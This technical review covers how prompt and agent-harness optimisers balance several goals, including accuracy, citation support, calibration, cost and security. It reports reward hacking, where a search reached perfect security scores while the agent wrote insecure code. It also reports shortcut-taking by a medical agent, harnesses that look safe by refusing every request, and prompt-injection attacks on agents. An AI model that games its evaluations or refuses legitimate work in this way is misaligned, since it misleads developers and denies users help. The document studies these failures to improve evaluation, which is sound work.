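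Adding an objective to the frontier changes which prompts GEPA tries to improve, but not which new prompts it accepts. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* include an evaluator that returns accuracy, efficiency and safety scores, with accuracy as the primary score. The reference page for GEPA's *EvaluationBatch* shows that GEPA adds up the primary scores to decide whether to accept a prompt. With that evaluator, GEPA would reject a prompt that made answers safer but no more accurate, so the prompt could not join the frontier.

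Developers can replace that test. GEPA's *Acceptance Criterion* page gives sample code that accepts a prompt if its total on any objective rises. This keeps more varied prompts in the pool, but it doesn't prevent large losses on other objectives, so it would accept a prompt that slightly improved support and ruined accuracy.

### Five ways to choose between three prompts

Suppose an optimiser has produced three prompts, P, Q and R. An answer counts as supported if its cited passages back all its claims. These hypothetical scores come from the same validation questions:

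| Prompt | Accurate | Supported | Both accurate and supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 78% | 60% | 50% |
| Q | 74% | 81% | 66% |
| R | 71% | 88% | 65% |

All three prompts lie on the Pareto frontier for accuracy and support, because each step from P to Q to R gives up accuracy and gains support. The frontier can rule out a prompt that another one beats, but it can't choose between these three. That takes a rule for combining the goals:

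| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 78 | 74 | 71 | P |
| Equal weights | 69 | 77.5 | 79.5 | R |
| Weights of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for support | 76.2 | 74.7 | 72.7 | P |
| Highest accuracy with support of at least 80% | Excluded | 74 | 71 | Q |
| Share of answers both accurate and supported | 50 | 66 | 65 | Q |

Adding support to accuracy in a weighted score may not change which prompt ranks first. Here P ranks first if support has less than 16% of the weight, Q between 16% and 30%, and R above 30%. A developer who would prefer Q is unlikely to guess a suitable weight before seeing the scores.

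A floor is easier to set because it is in the same units as the requirement. But it treats 79% and 81% very differently, even though the difference may be within the test's margin of error. If the 81% for Q came from 300 answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 77% to 85%. A cautious developer could require the lower end of the interval to meet the floor, much as RAGWarrant does for quality. Q would then fail, while R would pass with a lower end of about 84%.

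A floor also needs a rule for the start of the search, when every prompt may fall below it. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, a guide to the program-writing system AlphaEvolve, suggests returning a large negative score for any candidate that breaks a limit. If that penalty is the same for every failure, a prompt with 79% support scores no better than one with 10%. A penalty that grows with the shortfall would let the optimiser favour prompts closer to the floor.

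Counting only answers that are both accurate and supported stops good citations on some questions from making up for bad ones on others. Developers have to check each answer for both, because the separate averages don't determine how many answers meet both conditions. If 74% of answers are accurate and 81% are supported, the share that are both could be anywhere from 55% to 74%. This score gives no credit to a wrong answer with sound citations, whereas the medical agent's gated reward gave it partial credit.

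GEPA's objective setting also only picks a prompt for improvement if it scores highest on at least one objective. P scores highest on accuracy and R on support, so GEPA would never pick Q. GEPA's documentation gives a similar example, in which a prompt that does well on every objective but best on none is passed over. The hybrid and cartesian settings give such a prompt more chances to score highest on something. Developers can also write a selector that includes every prompt on the true frontier.

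Google Cloud recommends at most three to five objectives because, with too many, almost every program is the best at something and the search spends its time on trivial or noisy measures. It also says that a single weighted score is easier to understand and debug. Comet's *Multi-Metric Optimization* guide shows how to pass such a score to GEPA while logging each part separately, so a developer could notice support falling as the total rose.

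### Taking a real instruction apart

In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) gave an optimiser two written goals. In each round, their system runs the current prompt on the whole training set. One language model explains each wrong answer, and another groups the explanations into a report of recurring failures. The optimiser reads this report along with earlier ones and rewrites the prompt.

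The primary goal is to improve task performance, and the secondary goal is to "improve calibration (lower Brier / reduce overconfidence) without hurting task performance". Calibration is how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between that confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better.

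These two goals contain most of what an optimiser needs, but they leave some cases open:

| Element | What the instruction provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Task performance and calibration | Any other quality of the answers |
| Measures | The task's own score and the Brier score | How much of a change could be noise |
| Priority | Task performance comes first | Whether calibration has a minimum |
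| Tolerated loss | None in task performance | How far calibration may worsen |
| Conflicts | No calibration gain at the task's expense | What to do if a task gain harms calibration |

Other parts of the pipeline don't fully match these priorities. The optimiser's instruction is to stop when training-set performance levels off or further edits seem unlikely to help, so it might stop while calibration could still improve. The system chooses the final prompt by combining the task score with a penalty for poor calibration. If it subtracted the Brier score from accuracy, a prompt with accuracy of 0.68 and a Brier score of 0.20 would beat one with 0.70 and 0.25, although the written goals put task performance first.

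Fatahi Bayat and colleagues optimised prompts for GPT-4.1 on three tasks, using four different models as the optimiser. Both the task score and the Brier score improved in all 12 combinations of task and optimiser. The Brier improvement is weaker evidence for the secondary goal than it seems, because better accuracy alone can lower the Brier score. For example, a model that always claimed to be certain would have a Brier score equal to its error rate.

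GPT-4.1 started close to that point on HotpotQA, with an error rate of 0.445 and a Brier score of 0.438.

| Optimiser | Final error rate | Final Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.316 | 0.241 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.354 | 0.346 |

With GPT-5 as the optimiser, the Brier score fell well below the error rate, so the stated confidence had become more informative. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the two stayed close, and better accuracy could account for nearly all the improvement in the Brier score.

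GPT-5's final prompt for HotpotQA also shows how leaving a quality out of the goals can degrade it. It tells the model to answer with a bare "100" even if the source gives the number as approximate. This helps answers match the benchmark's short reference answers, but a reader no longer learns that the number is an estimate.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also gave GEPA feedback about confidence while still choosing prompts mainly on task performance. The Brier score improved in 11 of 12 combinations and the task score in 10. Their comparison with ordinary GEPA doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, because they report no Brier scores for ordinary GEPA and its starting score on HotpotQA was 46.6 instead of 57.6. They also didn't test their own optimiser without the secondary goal, so the effect of including that goal is unknown.

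### An instruction for correctness and attribution

A usable instruction names each dimension and how to measure it, sets the priority between them, limits the acceptable loss and covers conflicts. For correctness and attribution, it could read:

> Improve correctness, the share of final answers that match the reference answer, and support, the share of answers whose cited passages back every claim. First raise support to at least 80%. Then raise correctness as far as possible while keeping support at 80% or more. Never let correctness fall more than 5 percentage points below its starting level. If an edit improves one quality but breaks the limit on the other, revise or discard it. If you can't find an edit that meets both limits, keep the best prompt so far and report the conflict. Do not raise support by leaving out claims the reader needs or by declining questions the sources can answer.

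If the search starts from P, correctness must stay at 73% or more. Q meets both limits, but R's correctness is too low. The last paragraph is meant to prevent shortcuts like that of the medical search agent, which wrote shorter answers to avoid contradictions. A developer would still need to count omitted claims and refusals, because the optimiser could ignore that paragraph.

GEPA's *optimize anything* interface has one field for a written goal and another for background knowledge and constraints. Text in these fields influences what the optimiser proposes, and therefore the drift described earlier. It does not change the rule for accepting proposals.

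In the earlier example, the pipeline accepted 40% of proposals and drift lowered support by 0.2 points per round. If an instruction changed the average proposal from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 0.2, support would rise by 0.08 points per round. But if accepted proposals tended to have worse citations than rejected ones, a selection effect of −0.1 points per round would turn this gain into a loss of 0.02 points.

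The acceptance rule should therefore apply the same limits as the text. A batch of three questions is too small to test a floor of 80%, because it can only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. A developer could use the small batch to screen out obvious failures and apply the floor to the full validation set. GEPA stores each version's scores on every objective, so the developer can also apply the floor to the whole pool at the end instead of taking the version with the best average.

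### Adding stability to the score

In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) compared the same prompt optimiser when given one goal and when given two. The second goal was stability, which means that a model gives the same answer when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning. They measured stability with the flip rate, the share of answers that change between the original prompt and its paraphrases.

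In each round, a language model reads the current prompt, its scores and examples of its failures, then proposes new prompts. The best candidate replaces the current prompt if it scores higher. The accuracy-only optimiser leaves stability out of this score, while the joint optimiser weights accuracy and stability equally.

The study used three models on three tasks: judging whether a patient's record supports a request, judging whether a response is correct, and identifying a patient's type of multiple sclerosis. The table shows averages over the three models, each with three runs.

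| Task | Accuracy (%), accuracy-only | Accuracy (%), joint | Flip rate (%), accuracy-only | Flip rate (%), joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported requests | 70.4 | 65.4 | 21.2 | 10.8 |
| Correct responses | 62.2 | 58.6 | 25.7 | 15.0 |
| Multiple sclerosis type | 82.4 | 80.0 | 15.5 | 14.5 |

The joint score led to a lower flip rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and to lower accuracy in seven. On average, the flip rate fell by 7.4 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7. The test set had only 50 examples, so a 4-point difference in one run is two answers. The direction is fairly consistent, but the size of each trade-off is uncertain.

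The largest improvement in stability may not have been useful. Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate on supported requests fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy also fell, from 63.3% to 52.7%. A model that gave the same answer to every question would never flip, and on a yes-or-no task it could be right about half the time. Kolbeinsson and colleagues don't report whether the model's answers had become this uniform. The change still raised the joint score, accuracy minus flip rate, from 0.324 to 0.491, though a floor on accuracy would have blocked it.

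Kolbeinsson and colleagues also compared many prompts for one model and found that prompts with similar accuracy could have very different flip rates. Choosing prompts on accuracy alone therefore does little to ensure stability. However, stability is different from citation support. The two versions of the optimiser differed in their score weights, and the researchers mention no difference in their written instructions.

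### One added sentence about citations

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, changed only the wording of a prompt in AI-Q, an Nvidia system that writes long reports with citations. In AI-Q, several agents search the web and take notes, and an agent called the orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers traced faulty sentences in the final reports back through the system and found that 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. Most of these were citation mistakes, such as using a note that had no source.

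They therefore added the sentence "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's prompt. In a separate test, they replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the web pages. The table shows the results on 50 questions, with standard errors after the ± sign. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite, and citation precision is the share of citations that are relevant.

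| Version | Report quality | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 ± 0.4 | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 |
| Added sentence | 52.6 ± 0.6 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 |

Recall rose by 5.1 percentage points with the added sentence, and report quality didn't change. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Both versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more precise, but Hirsch and colleagues don't report one.

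A further trace gives some evidence that the sentence worked as intended. The orchestrator's share of all errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and citation mistakes fell from about 70% to 60% of the orchestrator's errors. The tracing relies on a language model, whose verdicts matched human reviewers' on 76% of 50 sentences.

The sentence went to the agent that writes the reports, not to an optimiser. A prompt optimiser could propose the same sentence, but average report quality was 52.6 with and without it, so a score that measured only quality would give little reason to keep it.

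### When feedback covers several criteria at once

Asking an optimiser to handle several goals can also weaken its feedback. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) optimised prompts for a model that rates news summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the source. One language model criticised the ratings, another turned the criticism into suggested edits, and a third rewrote the prompt. Each step could handle the criteria separately or together.

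The table shows the runs in which the system rejected any prompt that increased the rating error on a validation set. The scores are correlations with expert ratings, averaged over the four criteria and three runs. A judge model rated the focus of the suggested edits from 1 to 10.

| How the optimiser worked | Starting score | Best score | Focus of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate prompt for each criterion | 0.274 | 0.305 | About 9 |
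| One prompt, all steps separate | 0.284 | 0.284 | About 9 |
| One prompt, only the rewriting combined | 0.289 | 0.289 | About 9 |
| One prompt, suggestions and rewriting combined | 0.282 | 0.282 | About 4 |
| One prompt, all steps combined | 0.285 | 0.296 | About 4 |

In six of ten set-ups, even counting runs without the validation check, no optimised prompt beat the starting prompt, which only told the model to rate each criterion from 1 to 5. When one call produced suggestions for all four criteria, their average focus fell from 9.0 to 3.7. The suggestions for consistency, the criterion closest to citation support, were the least focused, at about 2.5.

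However, the focus score doesn't show that the advice became worse. The judge model had to give a low rating to suggestions that mostly addressed other criteria, so a note with excellent advice on all four criteria could score low on each. More focused suggestions didn't lead to better shared prompts either. The only shared prompt in the table that improved came from the version that combined every step, and its gain was not statistically significant.

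Darshan and Divekar then tested whether good instructions interfere with each other. They took the best instruction for each criterion from the separate runs and put all four in one prompt. The average correlation was between 0.120 and 0.232, depending on how they chose the instructions, compared with about 0.285 for the starting prompt. They suggest that the drop was mainly due to uneven length, since the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 words while the relevance instruction still had about four. They didn't test this by making the lengths equal.

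Even irrelevant text can interfere with a prompt. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score so that it searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics. The resulting prompt added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the answer instead of filling it in. A long new rule about citations could also interfere with an instruction that worked before, so a developer should measure both dimensions again after adding such a rule.

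Darshan and Divekar's results come from one dataset and one type of optimiser. Their four criteria also required four separate ratings, while answering and citing can both benefit from the same search. Their study is a reason to give the optimiser separate comments on correctness and support, and to test the combined prompt. It doesn't establish that two goals are too many.

### What a direct test would need

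None of these studies compares the same optimiser with and without attribution in its instruction. Kolbeinsson and colleagues changed the score, Hirsch and colleagues changed the instruction of the agent that writes the reports, and Darshan and Divekar changed how the optimiser handled a fixed set of criteria. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues gave their optimiser a second goal but never tested it without that goal.

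A direct test would compare four versions of one optimiser, all with the same starting prompt, models, questions and budget. The instruction would mention either correctness alone or both correctness and attribution, and the score would count either correctness alone or both. If mentioning attribution improves it only when the score also counts it, the instruction's effect depends on the acceptance rule. If attribution improves under both scores, the optimiser is keeping prompts that improve it even when the score doesn't reward them for doing so.

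The comments the optimiser reads would also have to stay the same, because a comment about an unsupported claim can reveal the second goal even when the instruction doesn't mention it. Researchers should record support for rejected prompts too, to separate drift from selection.

Such a test would need about 1,400 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 65% to 70%. It would also need several optimisation runs per version, because two runs with the same instruction can end with different prompts.

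## Agents that rewrite their own harness under one objective or several

An optimiser that edits an agent's whole harness can add code that checks the agent's citations, or delete that code to save money. Searches that scored harnesses on only one quality have often made another worse, and a search that scores only security can favour an agent that refuses every request. Scoring both qualities has generally produced better-balanced harnesses, but the second score can also be misleading, especially when the search repeatedly reuses a few tasks to measure it.

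### Why one edit affects several dimensions

*HARNESS PRO* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolved harness that gives each task a budget of tool calls. On a standard command-line task, the agent receives a reminder to avoid redundant checks after 14 calls and an instruction to finish and verify the work after 26. After 44 calls, the harness code blocks any more, which enforces the limit even if the model doesn't follow instructions to be brief.

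Every task runs through the harness, so one edit can change cost, speed and accuracy together. Pan and colleagues added budget reminders to a harness from RHO, an earlier method that optimises only for task success. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to large software projects, the cost per task fell from $2.68 to $1.75, but the pass rate fell from 80% to 75%. On Terminal-Bench 2, the cost fell from $1.09 to $0.92 and the pass rate stayed at 76.3%. Neither benchmark measures citations, but a limit on calls could also cut short the searches that support them.

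An edit's effect also depends on the other edits in the harness. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of changes from evolved harnesses separately. On Terminal-Bench 2, one starting agent succeeded in 69.9% of attempts. It scored slightly lower with either of two groups of changes alone (69.1% and 68.0%), but reached 72.6% with the complete evolved harness. On a banking benchmark, another agent scored higher with one group of changes (34.4%) than with its complete evolved harness (32.6%). Chance could explain some of these small differences. If they are real, a pipeline that tests every edit alone would discard edits that help only in combination and keep edits that later interfere with each other.

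### Higher scores with losses underneath

Wang and colleagues ran four optimisers on each combination of two harnesses and two benchmarks, producing sixteen evolved agents, all using GPT-5.4. The optimisers could edit the source code of the MiniSWE harness, but only outer parts of the Codex harness, such as prompts, skills and configuration. Each agent attempted either 97 banking tasks or 89 command-line tasks, with eight attempts per task.

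The average success rate rose in eleven of the sixteen cases. Every evolved agent solved some tasks that the starting agent never had, but failed all eight attempts at others that the starting agent had solved at least once. The table shows the results for Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), an optimiser that condenses records of past runs into evidence for its edits.

| Benchmark and harness | Change in success rate (points) | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in running cost |
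|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | +5.4 | 15 | 4 | +15% |
| Banking, Codex | +5.9 | 12 | 6 | +13% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | +4.4 | 4 | 3 | −18% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | +2.1 | 5 | 4 | +10% |

Another optimiser, HyperAgents, raised an agent's success rate on the banking tasks by 5.2 points. The agent solved 13 tasks that it had previously failed, but failed 10 that it had previously solved. Eight of the eleven agents whose success rates improved also cost more per attempt than before.

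Some of this turnover would appear even if the agents had not changed. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task has about a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the same agent took this eight-attempt test twice, it would have a 22% chance of solving the task the first time and not the second. The counts of gained and lost tasks therefore overstate how much evolution changed the agents' abilities.

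Wang and colleagues also read the records of 22 comparisons in which an agent's success on a task had changed a lot. In five, the main difference was how exactly the agent matched dates, product conditions or output to the evidence and the task's requirements, and success fell in four of those. In eight, the main difference was how the agent handled files and ordered its actions, and success rose in seven. The cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how common either change is, but they suggest that an agent can get better at managing a task while getting worse at matching details to its evidence.

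Wang and colleagues then modified one of the optimisers, A-Evolve. When several versions tied for the best score, the new optimiser built on the one that had regressed least on individual tasks. It also accepted an edit that left the score unchanged if the edit lowered the cost. Success rates rose in all four settings. The number of lost tasks fell from 6 to 2, 8 to 5 and 3 to 1 in three settings and stayed at 2 in the other. But the researchers also changed how the optimiser diagnosed failures and wrote edits, and they designed the changes after studying the same benchmarks, so the two tie-breaking rules may explain only part of the improvement.

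Retraining a model's weights can redistribute success even more sharply. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a 7-billion-parameter model that judges whether a source supports a claim. Each round targeted the kinds of error the model made most often. Round 1 only added rules to the prompt, while rounds 2 to 4 retrained the weights on new examples. The table shows the change in F1, in points, from the starting model.

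| Round | ClearFacts | FEVER | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prompt) | −0.7 | −0.5 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| 2 (weights) | +1.3 | +1.6 | −10.2 | +10.9 |
| 3 (weights) | 0.0 | +1.2 | −13.8 | +14.3 |
| 4 (weights) | −0.1 | +1.5 | −12.4 | +14.9 |

By round 4, TruthfulQA had fallen by 12.4 points, but a developer who watched only the average of the four scores or ClearFacts, the study's main measure, would have missed the loss. The average was 1 point above its starting level, and ClearFacts had hardly moved.

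Yuan and colleagues blame the new examples, which came from a single source and resembled some benchmarks more than others. They rule out simple overfitting because the loss remained in round 4, which used about four times as much data as round 3. They did not compare their targeted examples with randomly chosen ones, which would have tested whether the targeting itself caused the specialisation.

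### A security score that rewards refusal

Objectives often omit safety, but they can also omit usefulness. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched for harnesses that protect agents from attack. They point out that if the score counts only successful attacks, a harness can look safe by refusing every request.

Their tests of existing defences show that an attack score alone is not enough to judge a defence. They ran these tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, and measured how many ordinary tasks the agent completed and how many attacks succeeded. The table shows averages over three models.

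| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 12.8 |
| DRIFT | 38.9 | 1.6 |
| Progent | 9.7 | 2.9 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EvoSafeHarness | 75.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL and EvoSafeHarness both have a perfect attack score, but an agent protected by CaMeL completed none of its ordinary tasks. A search that optimised only the attack score would therefore rate the useful harness no higher than CaMeL. The result doesn't show which harness such a search would produce, because experts built CaMeL by hand and Li and colleagues did not adjust it for this benchmark.

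EvoSafeHarness gives its optimiser separate results for ordinary tasks, harmful requests from users and hidden instructions from attackers. On another benchmark, across fifteen combinations of model and field, the success rate fell from 50.9% to 12.6% for harmful requests and from 40.4% to 7.4% for hidden instructions. Completion of ordinary tasks fell less, from 83.1% to 79.8%.

Measuring usefulness also let the search remove bad defences. In one harness for telecom customer service, a broad safety policy blocked no attacks beyond those the other checks would have caught, but it lowered ordinary task completion by 10 points, and the search deleted it. A score based only on attacks would have been the same with or without the policy.

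Li and colleagues also adapted Meta-Harness, a general-purpose harness optimiser, to the same kind of problem. They scored each harness as the agent's task completion rate under attack minus the attack success rate. On new tasks, Meta-Harness scored 47.3 and EvoSafeHarness 61.9. By the same calculation, the undefended agent scored 52.0, so Meta-Harness appears to have lowered the agent's score. Li and colleagues blame excessive refusal and rules fitted to attacks already seen. The two optimisers differ in several ways, so this comparison can't separate those causes.

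### Searching for code that works and is secure

*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of giving the same optimiser one goal or two. Its agents write code, which counts as functional if it passes its tests and as secure if a known attack on it fails. The researchers ran Meta-Harness with feedback on function, security or both, then tested the results on 60 tasks that the search had not used, half with familiar kinds of fault and half with new ones. The table combines the two halves of SecRepoBench, a benchmark of real software projects.

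| Harness | Functional (%) | Secure (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 71.7 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| Meta-Harness, function only | 71.7 | 51.7 | 43.3 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | 61.7 | 58.3 | 43.3 |
| Meta-Harness, both goals | 71.7 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Harmony Harness | 80.0 | 80.0 | 76.7 |

Optimising for functionality alone left held-out functionality unchanged and lowered security by 5 points. Optimising for security alone lowered functionality by 10 points. Neither increased the share of the agent's code that was both functional and secure. The same optimiser raised that share to 50% when given both goals.

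These differences are small, since a 5-point difference is only three tasks. On a second benchmark, BaxBench, the function-only search lowered security on unfamiliar tasks from 46.4% to 39.3% but raised it slightly on familiar ones. On held-out tasks, searching for both goals produced no more code that was both functional and secure than searching for security alone. The evidence that one-goal searches have side effects is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding a second goal removes them.

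Harmony Harness keeps several harnesses at once, each with a different balance between function and security. It ranks them by their largest weighted shortfall from the best function and security scores found so far, rather than by an average, so it favours improving whichever quality is further behind. Suppose the best scores are 80% for function and 90% for security. Harness A scores 78% and 70%, while harness B scores 72% and 75%. With equal weights, an average ranks A slightly higher, by 74 to 73.5. But A's largest shortfall is 20 points and B's is 15, so Harmony Harness ranks B higher.

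The large gap between Harmony Harness and Meta-Harness also has other causes. Harmony Harness separates general improvements from those that suit only one benchmark, and it plans a new sequence of steps for each task. Yu and colleagues kept both features and compared several acceptance rules on the 30 tasks used in the search. The code was both functional and secure on 76.7% of tasks with the shortfall rule, 70% with a weighted sum and 60% with a hard limit on security. The first two results differ by only two tasks. With the shortfall rule but neither feature, the share was 63.3%.

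The hard limit did worst because it stopped rewarding security improvements once a harness had met the limit. However, function and security didn't conflict much in these tasks. By the end of one search, the same harness was the best found on both.

A larger test, on 357 short programming tasks from another benchmark, did show a small trade-off. The evolved harness produced secure code 89.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for an ordinary coding agent, but it produced functional code less often, 89.9% compared with 91.9%.

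### Different harnesses for different budgets

Pan and colleagues built HarnessPro to search for high performance and low cost. One language model analyses records of past runs, another plans improvements, and a third edits the harness. The planner works from three written instructions. The cost-focused one begins with "reducing average execution cost while preserving task correctness", and rules out savings from "skipping required work". The goal of the performance-focused one is "improving task success while continuing to eliminate avoidable expense", and the goal of the third is to balance the two.

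The selection step sets the trade-off between performance and cost, which none of these instructions specify. It discards any harness with a lower pass rate than the starting one, and any that another harness beats. From the rest it picks three, weighting cost twice as heavily as performance for the first, equally for the second and half as heavily for the third.

The table shows pass rates and average costs per task for GPT-5.5 with the Codex harness.

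| Harness | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.5%, $0.89 | 59.0%, $1.88 |
| RHO, success only | 76.3%, $1.09 | 80.0%, $2.68 |
| RHO, both goals, repeated rounds | 76.3%, $0.82 | 80.0%, $1.90 |
| HarnessPro, cost-focused | 72.9%, $0.43 | 72.3%, $0.80 |
| HarnessPro, balanced | 76.3%, $0.56 | 79.0%, $1.26 |
| HarnessPro, performance-focused | 80.8%, $0.72 | 80.7%, $1.97 |

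Searching for success alone raised costs by 22% and 43%. HarnessPro's balanced version had nearly the same pass rates as that search at about half the cost. RHO ran for only one round, though, so the fairer comparison is with the version that ran for several rounds and was also instructed to reduce cost. HarnessPro's balanced version was still about a third cheaper than that one. Its performance-focused version cost slightly more on SWE-Bench Pro and had a pass rate less than 1 point higher. The cost savings are clearer than the gains in success, since the 4.5-point lead over RHO on Terminal-Bench 2 amounts to fewer than three of the 59 test tasks.

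*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent's code unchanged and searches for a better plan each time the agent receives a request. The agent first makes one ordinary attempt. A model then writes three revised sets of rules for planning, using tools, checking work and stopping. Each set targets one goal: task performance, safety or the quality of the steps taken. After two rounds there are seven attempts. The system excludes any that did worse than the first on task performance or safety, then picks the remaining attempt with the best steps.

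On TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips within budgets and other constraints, the chosen attempts improved on the ordinary agent in all three respects with each of three models. They also scored higher on task performance and step quality than a search that used one weighted score. However, each request needs seven attempts and an evaluator that can score all of them. Scoring is easier for a travel plan with a fixed budget than for a question with no known answer.

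The step-quality score combines evidence support with valid tool use, coverage of the required information and avoidance of wasteful actions. Evidence support could therefore fall while the combined score rose, as happened with the medical agent's average rating.

### A perfect security score for insecure code

Adding a second score doesn't guarantee that the second quality improves. Yu and colleagues tried a version of their search in which the model that proposed edits could read the grader's raw error messages. The loop accepted any edit that did not lower the functional pass rate. On the 30 search tasks, this version scored 100% for both function and security. The starting harness had achieved both on 46.7% of them.

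The researchers read the code the agent had written and found that it was insecure, a case of reward hacking. The score came from running real attacks rather than from a judge model, and the harness could not change the grader. Yu and colleagues conclude that the loop failed because it evaluated edits on the same tasks the optimiser was learning from.

Less extreme versions of this problem are common. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier optimiser that combined the two goals in one score, raised security by 20 points on the search tasks but not at all on tasks with unfamiliar faults. Some of its edits were written as if every task contained the kind of fault most common in the search set. Harmony Harness's security gain also shrank, from 36.6 points to 20. Yu and colleagues therefore base their claims on held-out tasks, where Harmony Harness's code was both functional and secure 86.7% of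 the time for familiar kinds of fault and 66.7% for new ones.

EvoSafeHarness deals with this by adding a reviewer model that reads each proposed harness without seeing the test tasks. The reviewer sends back rules that depend on incidental details, such as a particular file name. Without the reviewer, the chosen harnesses scored at least as well during the search but 19.5 points lower on held-out tasks.

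### How small tests weaken a floor

A score can mislead even when the test is sound and the edits are honest. Suppose four new versions are exactly as good as the current one. On a small test, luck will put some above their true level and some below, and the pipeline will keep the luckiest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the errors are independent, the winner's measured gain will be too high by about:

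1.03 × √(v / n)

Here n is the number of test questions, and v is the per-question variance of the difference between the new and old versions' results. If v is 0.1, the gain is overstated by about 8 points with 16 questions and about 2 points with 256.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much the loop's score overstated true accuracy when models rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four candidates, which the loop tested on the same questions in every round. They estimated true accuracy on 600 held-out questions. The final score exceeded that estimate by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Most proposals after the first round were harmful, so the loop had many chances to accept a harmful edit that scored well by luck.

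GEPA's validation scores also overstated gains, by as much as 26 points when validation used 16 questions. Harness optimisers also keep whatever scores best, often on only 20 or 30 tasks, though Hu and Tang did not study edits to harness code.

These results matter for any developer who wants to set a minimum on a second dimension, such as requiring at least 80% citation support in each new version. The table shows how often a version would pass that requirement, assuming each question is independent.

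| True support | Passes with 16 questions | Passes with 256 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 3% |
| 85% | 79% | 99% |

With 16 questions, a version that should fail has a 40% chance of passing. If four such versions took independent tests, the chance that at least one passed would be 87%. Any version that passed would have a measured support of at least 81%, so the record would overstate its support by 6 points or more.

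A stricter floor would instead reject most of the good versions. If the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to reach 80%, a version would need a perfect score on 16 questions to pass. A version with 85% support would do that only 7% of the time, compared with 1% for a version with 75% support. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when they replayed old searches with a rule that limited losses on individual tasks. The original rules had kept the best candidate in fifteen sets of candidates, while the stricter rule kept it in only six.

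HarnessPro's floor can miss a drop in performance. Its search on Terminal-Bench 2 leaves about 20 tasks for validation, and each harness attempts each task once. If the starting harness passed 14 of them, a new one with a true pass rate of 60% would still have a 25% chance of passing at least 14. A language model also writes the tests, which missed about one failure in six in a preliminary check.

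Before a developer adds a floor on citation support, the pipeline doesn't use measurements of support to choose versions, so luck in those measurements has little chance to accumulate. Once the floor is in place, the pipeline selects versions partly because their measured support was high, so the developer needs a separate set of questions to find out how good the citations really are. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but individual estimates were still wrong by about 6 points. With a check of that size, the developer could not reliably distinguish a version with 78% support from one with 82%.
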